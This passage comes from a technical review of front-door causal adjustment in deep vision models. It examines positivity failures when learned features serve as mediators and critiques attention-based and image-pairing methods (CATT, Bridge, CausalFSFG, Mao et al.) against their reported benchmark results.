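Chatton, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026), in *The positivity assumption in causal mediation analyses?*, distinguish chance gaps, where a combination happens to be missing from the data and extrapolation may help, from structural gaps, where the combination cannot occur and no statistical procedure can help. In a survey of 6,224 students, with religious involvement as the mediator, they found 14 subgroups where few or no students were highly religious. They judged these gaps to be chance, since nothing prevents such students from being religious. In a network, the gaps are structural, because a picture of a gull cannot produce the features of a woodpecker.

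### Two models with the same data

Without the missing pairs, the data in the earlier numerical model do not determine the effect. When Z equals X, the data consist of P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.8 and P(Y=1 | X=0) = 0.2, with both values of X equally common. The original equation for Y fits these figures with an effect of 0.3, and the rival equation without confounding fits them with an effect of 0.6. A model in which the label copies C also fits, with an effect of zero.

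The front-door formula needs two probabilities that these data do not contain:

P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × P(Y=1 | Z=1, X=0)

P(Y=1 | do(X=0)) = 0.5 × P(Y=1 | Z=0, X=1) + 0.5 × 0.2

A network that takes z and x′ as inputs will output some number for each of them, and the number determines the answer:

| How the network treats unseen pairs | P(Y=1 \| Z=1, X=0) | P(Y=1 \| Z=0, X=1) | Effect |
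|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores x′ | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Gives z and x′ equal weight | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Ignores z | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |

All three networks fit the training data equally well because x′ and x are the same in every labelled example. The architecture and the training procedure determine which one is learned.

Li and colleagues encountered the case in the top row of this table when they considered feeding z and the features of x′ into f together. They rejected the idea because the layers could easily learn to ignore x′, and the adjustment would then return the ordinary conditional probability. CICF instead defines P(Y | z, x′) as the network's output after a gradient step on x′. This fills the empty cells, but no observation can show whether the values are correct.

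The problem with Z = X also arises with Z = h(X), for any h that produces at least two feature values. Suppose C determines which value a picture has. The data would then be the same whether the label depends on C or on h(X), but changing the picture would affect the label only if the label depends on h(X).

### What identification theory adds

*Constrained Identifiability of Causal Effects* (2024) notes that identifiability theorems usually assume strict positivity, under which every combination of observed values has nonzero probability. Proofs that the front-door effect is identifiable therefore don't cover a mediator that is a function of X. *Revisiting the General Identifiability Problem* (2022) shows that the do-calculus, Pearl's rules for rewriting interventional probabilities, is not sound without a positivity assumption.

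That paper also describes a weaker assumption from Shpitser and Pearl, which requires only that every treatment value can occur given the treatment's observed parents. X has no observed parents in the front-door graph, so the assumption requires only that every value of X can occur. The example with Z = X meets this assumption but leaves the effect undetermined, so the assumption, at least in this form, isn't enough for front-door adjustment. *On Positivity Condition for Causal Inference* (Hwang, Choe and colleagues, 2024) examines what the causal graph implies about positivity when the data lack strict positivity.

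In *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies*, Chen and Darwiche (2024) eliminate a deterministic variable from a causal graph by drawing an arrow from each of its parents to each of its children and then deleting it. They prove that this leaves identifiability unchanged if the variable is observed, has only observed parents, is neither treatment nor outcome, and does not appear in the positivity assumptions. The learned features Z = h(X) meet these conditions. Eliminating Z leaves an arrow from X to Y and a hidden C that points to both, which is the confounded graph that front-door adjustment was supposed to handle. Recording the features as well as the pictures therefore does not help identify the effect of X on Y.

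In a larger example, Chen and Darwiche find that an effect has an identifying formula much like the front-door one, but is no longer identifiable when a certain intermediate variable is a deterministic function of its parents. (Knowing that a hidden variable is deterministic can also make some effects identifiable.) Their theorem assumes that the function is unknown, whereas the designer of a network knows h exactly. The example with Z = X shows that knowing h doesn't help, because we still don't know how the label depends on Z and C.

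For impossible combinations, *Positivity* (2022) suggests changing the population, changing the quantity of interest, or relying on a parametric model. The study of ride tips changed the population by estimating the effect only for passengers who agreed to share. But with a deterministic mediator, pictures that share a value of Z have identical features, and among those pictures X has no effect through Z.

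The effect could be reported as a range instead of a single number. In the example, half of the cases have X = 0, and the data don't show how they would respond to X = 1. P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) can therefore lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9, and by the same reasoning P(Y=1 | do(X=0)) can lie anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6. The effect could be anything from −0.2 to 0.8, so even its sign is unknown. The remaining option is the parametric model, but a neural network is a very flexible one, and its behaviour on unseen pairs is hard to justify.

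### Assumptions in place of a mediator

Mao and colleagues are open about this. Their formula looks like the front-door formula, with a learned representation R in the place of Z, but a footnote says that R is "not exactly a mediator" because it stands in for both the image and its causal factors. They derive the formula from three assumptions of their own:

1. **Decomposition.** Each image consists of causal factors Z and spurious factors W. W contains low-level signals, such as patches of blue water or the texture of feathers, and may share hidden causes with the label. Z refines these signals into something like "waterbird shape", which the labeller uses.
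2. **Sufficient representation.** R keeps all the information about Z, so images with different causal factors never get the same representation.
3. **Selective prediction.** Given the representation r of one image and a second image x′, the network outputs P(y | z, w′), where z comes from the first image and w′ from the second.

The derivation is short. Under the decomposition, W affects the label only through Z, so setting the whole image has the same effect as setting Z. W blocks the back-door paths from Z to the label, which gives

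P(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(z)) = Σ_w′ P(y | z, w′) P(w′).

Every training image x′ contains some w′, so the sum can run over training images. The other two assumptions then allow the network's output P̂ to replace P(y | z, w′), and averaging over samples of r gives

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_r P̂(r | x) Σ_x′ P̂(y | r, x′) P(x′).

The argument relies mostly on selective prediction, the assumption that the network gives the right answer for combinations of two different images that are missing from the data. Mao and colleagues try to make this assumption hold through the network's design. The second image enters as small patches, which destroys its overall shape, and the part of the network that combines the two inputs has limited capacity. But the two inputs always come from the same class during training, so training never checks the output for a waterbird's representation combined with a landbird's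 patches against a label.

Decomposition is also a stronger assumption than it seems. Mao and colleagues call Z "a direct function of W". If that is literally true, w′ determines the causal factors, and the pairs (z, w′) are as impossible as before. If the same patches can form different shapes, the pairs can occur, but the variation in shape must not depend on the hidden concept that also influences the labeller. It is hard to see why the concept of a waterbird would affect the patches but not how they fit together. Mao and colleagues accept that the assumption may fail in some settings, but believe it is approximately true in many practical ones.

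### Whether a failed mediator is harmless

Nguyen and colleagues require the mediator to capture all and only the semantic features of an image, meaning those that always predict the label. In their proof sketch, they suggest that annotators might use only these features when labeling, for instance by noticing the main objects. This is a better argument for full mediation than one based on the network's structure. However, the argument depends on the network already being able to separate semantic features from shortcuts, which was the original problem. Positivity also still fails, because no picture of a horse has the semantic features of a giraffe.

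They also warn against using the identity map, Z = X, because it could let confounding features into the mediator. Yet the identity map meets all three graph conditions, because Z then has no cause other than X and carries all of X's effect. Positivity rules it out, along with every other informative function of X.

Nguyen and colleagues say that if the mediator does capture some spurious features, their method "simply reverts" to ERM. This happens in the top row of the table above, where the network ignores x′. A network that relied on x′ instead would miss a real effect, so the claim depends on how the network behaves and does not follow from the formula.

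A mediator can also fail by omitting something the annotator used. The method is then not guaranteed to fall back to ERM, even in principle. In Bellemare and Bloem's simulations, omitting one of two mediators left the front-door estimate further from the truth than the naive estimate.

### Adding noise to the features

Making Z random restores positivity. If the network adds Gaussian noise to h(X), or samples a representation as Mao and colleagues do, any value of Z can occur with any picture.

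Adding noise breaks full mediation. If the network in the example with Z = X makes a noisy copy of X by flipping it in 10% of cases, all four cells contain data and the front-door estimate is now defined. But the noisy copy played no part in generating the labels, so P(Y=1) is 0.8 when X = 1 and 0.2 when X = 0, whatever value the copy has. The inner sum of the front-door formula is therefore 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 for both values of the copy, and the estimated effect is zero, although the true effect is 0.3 in one of the models above and 0.6 in another.

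Randomness in the mediator helps only if that randomness affected the label. In the original example, Z differed from X in 10% of cases, and Y depended on the actual value of Z. In the study of ride tips, the matching algorithm determined which passengers shared a ride.

Rahman and Kocaoglu (2024), in *Modular Learning of Deep Causal Generative Models for High-dimensional Causal Inference*, give an example in which the mediator is an image. X is whether a patient has Covid symptoms, Z is a chest X-ray, and Y is a diagnosis of pneumonia. The hidden confounder is which of two cities the hospital is in, since this may affect both how often people fall ill and how well trained the doctors are. The X-ray is a separate measurement that differs between patients with the same symptoms, and the diagnosis depends on it. The graph assumes that the city does not directly affect the X-rays, for example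 through different scanners. The remaining difficulty is computational, because the front-door formula averages over all possible X-rays. To handle this, they train generative networks arranged like the causal graph and draw samples from them.

Rahman and Kocaoglu also prove that if such a model has the right graph and reproduces the observed distribution, it gives the right answer for every identifiable effect. The theorem does not cover effects that are not identifiable, so when Z = X, two networks could match the data perfectly and still disagree about the effect, as the two equations for Y did.

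### Conditional front-door adjustment

Another line of work relaxes the graph conditions. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Inference with Conditional Front-Door Adjustment and Identifiable Variational Autoencoder*, allow observed variables V to affect the mediator as well as X and Y. In the smoking example, age may influence smoking, tar and cancer. Z must still carry all of X's effect, but it is now enough that V blocks the back-door paths from X to Z, and that X and V together block those from Z to Y. The formula becomes

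P(Y | do(x)) = Σ_v P(v) Σ_z P(z | x, v) Σ_x′ P(Y | z, x′, v) P(x′ | v).

This is the adjustment within groups that Huber describes, with v defining the groups. It relaxes the two conditions about back-door paths, which deterministic features already satisfy, but not positivity, because the formula still requires each z to occur with every x′ in the group. Xu and colleagues define identifiability only for distributions in which every combination has positive probability.

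The way CFDiVAE learns a mediator is more relevant. The method assumes that a real mediator exists but was not recorded, and reconstructs it from at least three independent proxies. If the mediator is tar in the lungs, the proxies could be later sputum and urine tests. A variational autoencoder, a network that represents each case by a probability distribution over hidden values, infers the mediator from the proxies, X and V. The learned mediator Z can therefore contain information that X does not.

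Xu and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data generated from the graph they assume. With 10,000 cases, its average error was 3%, compared with 21% to 23% for methods that adjusted only for the observed variables. With 500 cases, its error was 86%. The method also needs proxies with little noise, and its estimation step so far handles only discrete data and linear models.

For photographs, suitable proxies would be separate records of what the annotator noticed, perhaps eye movements or a description written before choosing the label. Features that a network computes from the photograph alone cannot replace these records, because they contain no information about how two annotators differed in what they noticed in the same picture.

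## Front-door adjustment inside attention layers

An attention layer outputs a weighted average, and the front-door formula contains two averages, one over the mediator Z and one over other inputs x′, so several groups have implemented the formula with attention layers. They accept learned features as the mediator, despite the positivity problem, and focus on how to incorporate x′.

As in the dictionary modules, attention weights a set of items by how well they match a query vector q. In full, each item, such as a region of an image, has two vectors of its own, a key k_i for the comparison and a value v_i for the average:

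α_i = exp(q·k_i) / Σ_j exp(q·k_j), output = Σ_i α_i v_i.

In self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from the same input, so each region of an image can take in information about the others. Captioning systems also use top-down attention, where the query comes from the words written so far and the keys and values come from the image.

### Captioning without the pre-training data

Captioning systems usually get their image features from a network that someone else pre-trained. *Deconfounded Image Captioning* treats the pre-training dataset as the confounder, because it shapes both the features and the words the captioner learns to attach to them. If most apples in the captions are red, for example, the captioner may call a green apple red. Back-door adjustment would average over the concepts in the pre-training dataset, but people who download a network often can't access that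 data. The paper therefore uses the front-door formula.

The choice of confounder is questionable because the pre-training dataset is the same for every picture, and the concepts that the network extracts from a picture are effects of X, as are the scene clusters in CCIM.

The system's mediator is a set of 9,590 statements from ConceptNet, a public database of common-sense facts such as "apple is red" and "car at location road". The system uses the image features to retrieve related statements, and the captioner chooses its words from them. The paper rejects using the image regions selected by attention as the mediator because one picture shows only a few of the concepts in the pre-training data. The system learns a dictionary of typical visual features from the training images and averages its entries to get x′.

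However, the network doesn't match its causal graph, because the attended image features also go straight to the layers that predict the next word. The picture can therefore influence the caption directly, not only through the statements.

On the MS-COCO photo collection, the mediator alone raised CIDEr-D from 125.3 to 126.5, and adding the dictionary for x′ raised it to 127.6. The share of captions that mentioned an object not in the photo fell from 13.7% to 12.3% and then to 10.5%. The dictionary accounted for about half of the improvement on both measures, although it also gave the network more parameters. The full system, which also adjusts for the vocabulary used to select the statements, reached a CIDEr-D of 128.2.

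### Causal Attention

A year later, the same three researchers and a fourth replaced the ConceptNet statements with the attended image regions they had previously rejected. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) call their module CATT in *Causal Attention for Vision-Language Tasks*. In their main example, a captioner trained on many images of people riding horses learns to infer "riding" from a person and a horse, so it also describes someone driving a horse-drawn carriage as riding. They argue that more data won't solve this because some combinations are more common in the world.

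Ordinary attention can be described as selecting some evidence z from the input x and predicting Y from it, which gives Σ_z P(z | x) P(Y | z). The front-door formula replaces P(Y | z) with Σ_x′ P(Y | z, x′) P(x′), which averages the prediction over inputs x′.

CATT estimates the averages over z and x′ with separate attention operations:

- In-sample attention computes Ẑ = Σ_z P(z | h(x)) z. Its keys and values come from the current input.
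- Cross-sample attention computes X̂ = Σ_x′ P(x′ | f(x)) x′. Its keys and values come from a global dictionary that stands for the rest of the training set.

Here h and f are functions that turn the input into queries, and the attention weights serve as the probabilities. The network then combines the two results and makes one prediction,

P(Y | do(x)) ≈ softmax[g(Ẑ, X̂)],

where g stands for the remaining layers. This relies on NWGM to move both averages inside the softmax.

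Attending to every training image would take too much computation, so the dictionary has to be compact. An object detector extracts features for the regions in each training image. K-means clusters these features, and the cluster centres become the initial entries. The dictionary for BUTD, a captioner with a single attention layer, has 1,000 entries. The versions for transformers, which stack many attention layers, have 500 entries for images and 500 for words. Training adjusts the entries along with the rest of the network, so an entry that starts as an average of similar regions may no longer resemble any region by the end.

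The dictionary is meant to separate things that usually appear together. Most snowboarders in the caption data are men, so a captioner can learn to write "man" whenever an image contains a snowboard. Yang, Zhang and colleagues reason that if the predictor received the person combined with a bike, a mirror or a brush from other images, it would have to base its word on the person. But CATT blends the dictionary entries into one vector before passing them to the predictor, so the predictor never receives the person combined with a mirror.

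CATT improved every model tested. The table gives CIDEr-D for captioning and accuracy in per cent for the other tasks. LXMERT is a transformer pre-trained on pairs of images and sentences.

| Task and model | Without CATT | With CATT |
|---|---|---|
| Captioning, BUTD | 125.3 | 128.3 |
| Captioning, transformer | 128.5 | 131.7 |
| Questions about images, BUTD | 65.7 | 67.3 |
| Questions about images, transformer | 69.8 | 71.3 |
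| Questions about images, LXMERT | 72.2 | 73.0 |
| Statements about pairs of images, LXMERT | 74.4 | 76.0 |

In the first row, CATT matched the full system from *Deconfounded Image Captioning* without using outside facts. Both started from the same baseline score. Adding CATT to LXMERT increased pre-training from 816 to 960 GPU-hours.

Some of the results concern bias directly. With CATT, the transformer's captions mentioned an absent object 9.7% of the time instead of 12.1%, and its accuracy on gender words rose from 82% to 92%. These large changes are what we would expect if the captioner relied less on what usually appears alongside an object, but a captioner that simply recognised things better would also improve on both measures. The captioning test images came from the same collection as the training images, so the scores don't show what happens when the usual pairings change.

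### Causal reading or extra memory

CATT adds trainable vectors to a network, which could help whether or not they represent other inputs. The ablations give some evidence on this:

| Version | Captioning, transformer | Questions, LXMERT | Image pairs, LXMERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No CATT | 128.5 | 69.5 | 74.8 |
| Random initial entries | 129.8 | 69.8 | 75.2 |
| Separate weights for the two attentions | 130.6 | 70.1 | 75.8 |
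| 100 entries | 131.1 | 70.1 | 75.9 |
| 500 entries (full method) | 131.7 | 70.4 | 76.4 |

The number of parameters alone can't explain the improvement in scores. In the full method, the two attention operations share their weights, so the dictionaries are the only new parameters in the transformer. Giving each operation its own weights adds more parameters but lowers the scores.

Initialising the entries randomly preserved between a quarter and two fifths of the gain. Random entries were never averages of training inputs, so this part of the gain probably comes from the extra memory. The rest depends on starting from the clusters. This fits the causal interpretation, but cluster centres may also be a better starting point because the shared weights have to process them in the same way as real regions. Yang, Zhang and colleagues themselves attribute the benefit of starting from clusters to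 keeping both outputs in the same representation space.

M² Transformer, a captioner that adds learned memory vectors to the keys and values of its image attention without using a causal formula, scored 131.2 on the same captioning test, against 131.7 for CATT. The two networks differ in other ways, so the scores give only a rough idea of what memory can do without the formula.

None of the ablations changes how cross-sample attention weights the entries, which matters most for the causal reading.

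### Averaging over inputs or retrieving similar ones

The front-door formula weights the other inputs by P(x′), which is the same for every x, whereas CATT weights them by P(x′ | f(x)), which depends on how well each entry matches a query made from x. Yang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this difference in their supplement. They keep the query because without it the output would be the same vector for every input, and they add that the query can also be seen as increasing the model's representation power.

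The earlier numerical example shows what such weights can do. The true effect there is 0.24, and the raw gap is 0.54. Suppose the inner average gives weight w to the value of x′ that equals x and 1 − w to the other value, with everything else in the formula correct:

| Weight w on x′ = x | P(Y=1) for X = 1 | P(Y=1) for X = 0 | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (front-door formula) | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
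| 0.7 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.54 |

The more weight the layer gives to inputs like x, the less confounding it removes. At w = 1, the formula becomes Σ_z P(z | x) P(Y | z, x), which equals P(Y | x), so a layer that retrieved only matching inputs would remove none of the confounding.

Attention doesn't have to favour similar entries, because the network learns how to compare queries with keys. But the usual training loss is lowest when the network's output equals P(Y | x), which in this example means w = 1. The loss doesn't train the attention weights to match P(x′). CATT's equations also leave out the frequencies, so they give a cluster of ten thousand regions no built-in advantage over a cluster of ten.

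Fixed weights in the same layer wouldn't solve the problem, because X̂ would then be a constant and, if g is linear, would act as a bias term, as in CERES. CATT averages before the softmax, so X̂ can only be a constant or a retrieved vector.

In the captioners with top-down attention, the query comes from the words generated so far instead of directly from the picture. Those words can't serve as the background variables v in conditional front-door adjustment, which uses weights P(x′ | v) for cases that share the same v. These variables must describe conditions that were in place before the picture, whereas a half-written caption is a consequence of it.

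*Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) uses the same kind of layer, with attention over learned "prompt" vectors, but describes it as back-door adjustment, with the keys standing for values of the confounder. It then applies a singular value decomposition to the attention map and keeps the main directions, which it takes to be the causal signals. If the entries of a CATT dictionary start out random, its cross-sample attention is also attention from the input to a set of learned vectors, so we can't tell from the calculation whether those vectors represent confounders or other inputs.

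### Other inputs in recent classifiers

More recent modules differ in how much of any other input they use. *CausalMixNet* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) diagnoses disease from medical images with a network that mixes features from image patches. The mediator Z consists of learned features meant to describe lesions, and two components of the network are designed to improve them. A mixture of patch features stands in for x′ and supplies the keys and values for an "inter-attention" layer. The mixing is meant to approximate the average causal effect. Patches keep more of the detail of real images than cluster centres do, but the attention layer still weights them by how well they match a query.

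*CausalMixNet* reports better accuracy and F1 scores than existing methods on data from both familiar and new domains, with an average improvement of 3% over the closest competitor. The two networks also differ in ways other than the front-door module, so the comparison doesn't show how much the module adds to a given backbone.

In *CausalFSFG*, Yang, Xu and Peng (2025) compare few-shot classifiers with a plain baseline on bird species, dog breeds and car types that were not in the training data. In each round, the classifier gets one or five labelled "support" images for each of five new classes and must sort 15 unlabelled "query" images per class. Yang and colleagues argue that the small selection of classes and images acts as a confounder. But they also describe the selection as random, and random selection makes a classifier's estimates noisy without confounding them.

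The mediator in CausalFSFG is a combination of features from four depths of the backbone. The network computes one weight map per depth, and the paper treats these weights as P(z | x). But all four sets of features are present for every image, so the weights describe how the network blends them, not how likely each value of Z is.

The other inputs x′ are the support and query images of the same round. Yang, Xu and Peng write the average over x′ as the mean prediction over the support images plus the mean prediction over the query images. Each mean is a probability distribution over the classes, so their sum adds up to 2 instead of 1. The slip has no practical consequence, because the network doesn't compute either mean:

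- For the query images, it picks out a few positions in each image's feature map and strengthens them. The calculation uses only that image. The paper describes this as interaction between query images because the same convolution processes all of them, but that is true of any convolutional layer.
- For the support images, it averages the features of each class into a prototype, uses attention to reconstruct the query image's features from each prototype, and favours the class whose prototype lies closest to its reconstruction.

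The second step uses other inputs only as the labelled examples that any few-shot classifier needs for comparison. It doesn't average predictions over inputs from different classes.

The gains over the baseline are large. The table shows accuracy in per cent on birds with one support image per class, for a small backbone with four convolutional layers and for the deeper ResNet-12:

| Version | Four-layer network | ResNet-12 |
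|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 64.8 | 81.0 |
| Features from several depths | 77.1 | 85.6 |
| Masking and reconstruction | 73.5 | 84.5 |
| Both | 81.9 | 87.1 |
| FRN | 74.9 | 84.3 |
| Bi-FRN | 79.1 | 85.4 |

The baseline has the same scores as ProtoNet, a simple method that compares each query image with the average of each class. FRN and Bi-FRN are earlier methods that reconstruct features without a causal formula. FRN does about as well as CausalFSFG's masking and reconstruction step, so reconstruction probably explains most of that step's gain. Combining features from several depths is a common way to improve a small network, and here it helped the small network far more than it helped ResNet-12. The bird images were cropped to the bird, which leaves little background to remove.

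### An average that contains no other input

In *Bridge*, Hong, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply the formula to object detection with large pre-trained vision models, such as DINOv3 and SAM. They keep the pre-trained model fixed and train a detector on top of it. In one of their examples, a detector trained on about 3,000 street scenes labels a bicycle next to a pedestrian as a rider.

Bridge obtains the mediator Z by applying a small convolutional block to the pre-trained features. To estimate the average over x′, it takes the feature vector u at each position of the current image and carries out two steps:

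1. Compare u with a set of learned vectors, called sample queries, and combine the results into a single number a.
2. Project a·u onto a smaller space spanned by learned basis vectors.

Bridge treats Z in the same way, then adds the two projections and Z itself to form the output.

This calculation uses no other image. The average of x′ should be the same for every image, but this estimate is a filtered copy of the image's own features. Hong and colleagues say that the sample queries absorb information about the whole training set, as all trained weights do. Because the pre-trained model is fixed and the training set is finite, a single pass through the images would give the average feature vector, although Hong and colleagues say that exact expectations are intractable in such complex feature spaces. Adding that vector to the features would again shift them by a constant.

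Whatever the module does, it helps under distribution shift. Across DINOv2, DINOv3 and SAM, Bridge improved mean average precision on all five benchmarks, by between 0.6 and 5.4 points. With DINOv3, they also compared it with a front-door module based on cross-attention, which they adapted from a navigation system:

| Test images | DINOv3 alone | Cross-attention | Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street scenes from another dataset | 57.8 | 58.5 | 58.9 |
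| Street scenes in fog | 57.7 | 60.5 | 61.6 |
| Street scenes at night, in rain or in fog | 48.6 | 48.2 | 50.8 |
| Drone images in darkness or fog | 47.1 | 46.8 | 48.4 |
| Clip art, comics and watercolours | 72.7 | 71.6 | 73.3 |

The cross-attention module helped in fog but hardly anywhere else, and on three of the five benchmarks performance was worse with it than without it. This is a reason for caution about designs like CATT, although the result comes from a rival team's adaptation of a method built for another task.

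The ablations for Bridge suggest that its gain doesn't come from anything like averaging over inputs. On the foggy street scenes, the basis vectors raised DINOv3's score from 57.7 to 60.9, while the sample queries, which are meant to represent other inputs, added only 0.7. Compression doesn't explain most of the gain either. The best version used an eighth as many basis vectors as feature dimensions, but a version with 90% as many, which filters out very little, still scored 60.9. A simpler explanation may be that a fixed backbone benefits from any trainable layers that adapt its features to the task. Comparing Bridge with a plain convolutional block that has the same number of parameters would help test this.

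### An experiment that could tell

An experiment to test whether cross-sample attention averages over inputs or retrieves similar ones would have to change only how the weights depend on x. The backbone, dictionary, parameter count and training schedule should stay the same. The sharpness of the weights should also stay the same, because blending two entries gives a different kind of vector from blending five hundred.

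One way to test whether CATT's gain comes from retrieval is to swap the queries. For each image, the network would compute the cross-sample weights from the query of another, randomly chosen training image, both in training and at test time. The weights would be just as sharp and would use each entry just as often overall, but they would carry no information about x. If the gain remained after the swap, retrieval could not be the cause. If it disappeared, the gain would depend on the match between x and the entries, which the front-door formula excludes.

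There is reason to expect it to vanish. A randomly chosen vector carries no information about the label, so the network may learn to ignore it during training and then behave like one with ordinary attention.

A second version should freeze the entries at the cluster centres so that they still represent training inputs. A third should draw several entries according to cluster size, make a separate prediction with each, and average the predicted probabilities. This third version would test fixed weights without turning x′ into a constant.

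An experiment could test whether the module retrieves similar inputs or removes confounding by varying the correlation between snowboards and gender in the test captions, as Landeiro and Culotta did with city and gender in tweets. If the module retrieves similar inputs, it should help most when the test images pair snowboards and gender as the training images did, and less as that pairing weakens or reverses. If it removes confounding, its advantage should grow as the pairing moves away from the training data, and it might lower the score slightly when the pairing is unchanged.

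## Pairing an input with other training images

CATT merges the other inputs into one vector, whereas the front-door formula averages a separate prediction P(Y | z, x′) for each x′. Three methods follow the formula more closely by pairing each picture x with individual training pictures x′. Mao and colleagues feed the network patches of x′ alongside x, and Nguyen and colleagues repaint x in the style of x′. In CICF, Li and colleagues use x′ to change the network's weights.

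The data contain no such pairs, so each method's design determines what the network predicts for them. Each method also changes something else, such as the architecture, the training images or the optimiser, which makes it harder to tell how much the averaging contributes.

### Patches from a second image

Mao and colleagues' method has two stages. First, an encoder turns x into a representation r. The encoder is a variational autoencoder for coloured digits and a pre-trained network for photographs. A small network then learns to predict the label from r and x′. It receives x′ as a bag of patches, which are small crops without position information. Three convolutional layers process the patches, and two fully connected layers combine the result with r.

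To classify a new picture, the method samples 10 representations and pairs each with 256 training images. It then averages the 2,560 predictions.

The patches are meant to capture the shortcut. A bag of patches from a photo of a bird on a lake keeps the colour and texture of the water but loses the outline of the bird. Mao and colleagues reason that once the network has learned the background from the patches, learning it again from r would not lower the training loss. Because the network is small, it should use r for the shape. At test time the patches come from random images, so the averaging should remove the effect of whatever the network learned from them.

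### Which image supplies the patches

This argument depends on which image supplies the patches during training, and the paper is inconsistent about this. In one passage, r and the patches come from the same image. In another passage and in the published algorithm, x′ is drawn at random from the same class as x.

If r and the patches come from the same image, the patches provide a record of the background, much as users' gender did for Landeiro and Culotta's tweet classifier. The network can then learn what the shape adds once the background is known. But r also contains the background, and the network can reach the same training loss by taking the background from r instead. Averaging over x′ would then leave the shortcut in place. The method therefore relies on the background being easier to learn from the patches than from r, which may not be true when r comes from a large pre-trained network.

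If x′ is a different image from the same class, the background in r remains useful. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) gives the counts for the Waterbirds training set:

| | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbirds | 184 | 3,498 |

A second image from the same class shows that class's usual background 95% of the time, regardless of the background of x. Water in one image multiplies the odds of "waterbird" by about 19, and water in both by about 361. Using the background in r as well as the patches therefore lowers the training loss.

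We can also work out what a perfectly trained network would compute under the same-class rule. Given the class, x and x′ are independent, so Bayes' rule gives

P(y | r, x′) ∝ P(y | r) P(x′ | y).

The factor P(y | r) is the ordinary classifier, including its shortcut. Suppose the two classes are equally common and the ordinary classifier gives an image of a waterbird on land a 0.2 probability of being a waterbird. Pairing the image with patches of water raises this to 0.83, and pairing it with patches of land lowers it to 0.01. The average is 0.42, so the prediction is still "landbird". With two equally common classes, the averaged prediction of such a network always favours the same class as P(y | r). Under this rule, averaging can make the classifier more robust only if the small network does not reach the best possible fit.

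If x′ were drawn from all classes, it would contain no information about the label of x, so the network would do best to ignore it, and averaging over x′ would change nothing.

### What averaging adds to the patches

Mao and colleagues also tested a version that makes a single forward pass instead of averaging. Accuracies in the table are percentages. Coloured MNIST shows the ten digits on coloured backgrounds. ImageNet-Rendition contains art, cartoons and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches of all 1,000. The three ImageNet rows use features from SimCLR, a network pre-trained without labels.

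| Test images | ERM | One pass | Full averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 52.0 | 71.6 | 77.9 |
| Waterbirds, same distribution as training | 97.3 | 96.8 | 96.8 |
| Coloured MNIST, changed colours | 8.3 | 38.8 | 51.4 |
| Coloured MNIST, same distribution as training | 99.5 | 97.4 | 82.9 |
| ImageNet-9, adversarial backgrounds | 27.7 | 28.4 | 29.4 |
| ImageNet-Rendition | 37.8 | 35.7 | 38.3 |
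| ImageNet-Sketch | 27.4 | 24.9 | 29.5 |

On Waterbirds, a single pass achieved three quarters of the improvement over ERM. That part of the improvement must come from the architecture or training procedure. Testing the same representation and small network without patches would show whether the patches matter, but the published comparison doesn't include that test.

The full method also scored slightly higher than Group DRO, which reached 76.9% here. Group DRO uses background labels to minimise the loss on the worst group. Its score seems low, since *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists it at 91.4%.

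It is unclear which patches the one-pass version used. Mao and colleagues set both sample sizes to 1, which suggests one random x′. But they call it a "traditional single forward pass", which suggests patches from the input image itself. The coloured MNIST results fit the second reading better. If 97.4% of random pairings gave the right digit, averaging over many pairings should do about as well, yet full averaging reached only 82.9%.

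On that reading, replacing a picture's own patches with random ones lowers accuracy when the colours are familiar and raises it when they change. We would expect this from removing a shortcut, and ordinary ensembling would not explain it. It is the best evidence that the method works as Mao and colleagues intended. But it doesn't show that the network needs to average over real images, since a fixed, uninformative patch input might have the same effect.

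The gains on ImageNet are smaller and harder to interpret. Mao and colleagues tested three networks pre-trained without labels, and for all three, one pass did worse than ERM on both Rendition and Sketch. With averaging, the method beat ERM by 0.4 to 2.1 points. For three networks pre-trained on labelled images, the full method beat ERM by 5 to 9 points, but one pass alone provided more than half of each gain. RSC, which suppresses the features a network relies on most, beat the full method on Rendition for two of these three networks.

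Neither dataset had a separate validation split, so Mao and colleagues used the same images to choose each method's best model and to report its accuracy. This tends to inflate scores and makes differences of a percentage point or less hard to trust.

They also varied the number of images x′ and found that accuracy improved markedly once there were more images than classes. This makes sense if each x′ pushes the prediction towards its own class, because the pushes can cancel only if all classes are represented. By that standard, 256 images are too few for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-Sketch.

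### A reimplementation with more varied images

Gendron, Witbrock and Dobbie (2024), in *Robust Domain Generalisation with Causal Invariant Bayesian Neural Networks*, reimplemented the method and tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They created a distribution shift by moving the test images within the frame. The reimplementation was less accurate than an ordinary ResNet-18, with 68.2% against 73.9% on unshifted images and 50.7% against 59.9% under the mildest shift.

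This is only weak evidence against the original method. To match the size of their own model, they replaced the small patch network with a modified ResNet-18, removing the capacity limit that Mao and colleagues rely on. Moving an image within the frame also doesn't change a shortcut the way swapping backgrounds does. They themselves suspect that the autoencoder's training objective, which rewards accurate image reconstruction, caused the poor result.

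Their own model, CIB, draws x′ from the whole training set instead of from the same class. One encoder processes the input and 16 of these context images. CIB adds each context image's representation to the input's, predicts from each sum, and averages the predictions. It also averages over 16 random samples of some of the network's weights.

To stop the network from ignoring the context images, Gendron and colleagues mix the labels. The input's own label gets 40% of the weight in the training target, and the labels of the context images share the other 60%. This trains the network to use x′, but only to identify the classes the context images show, which has nothing to do with confounding.

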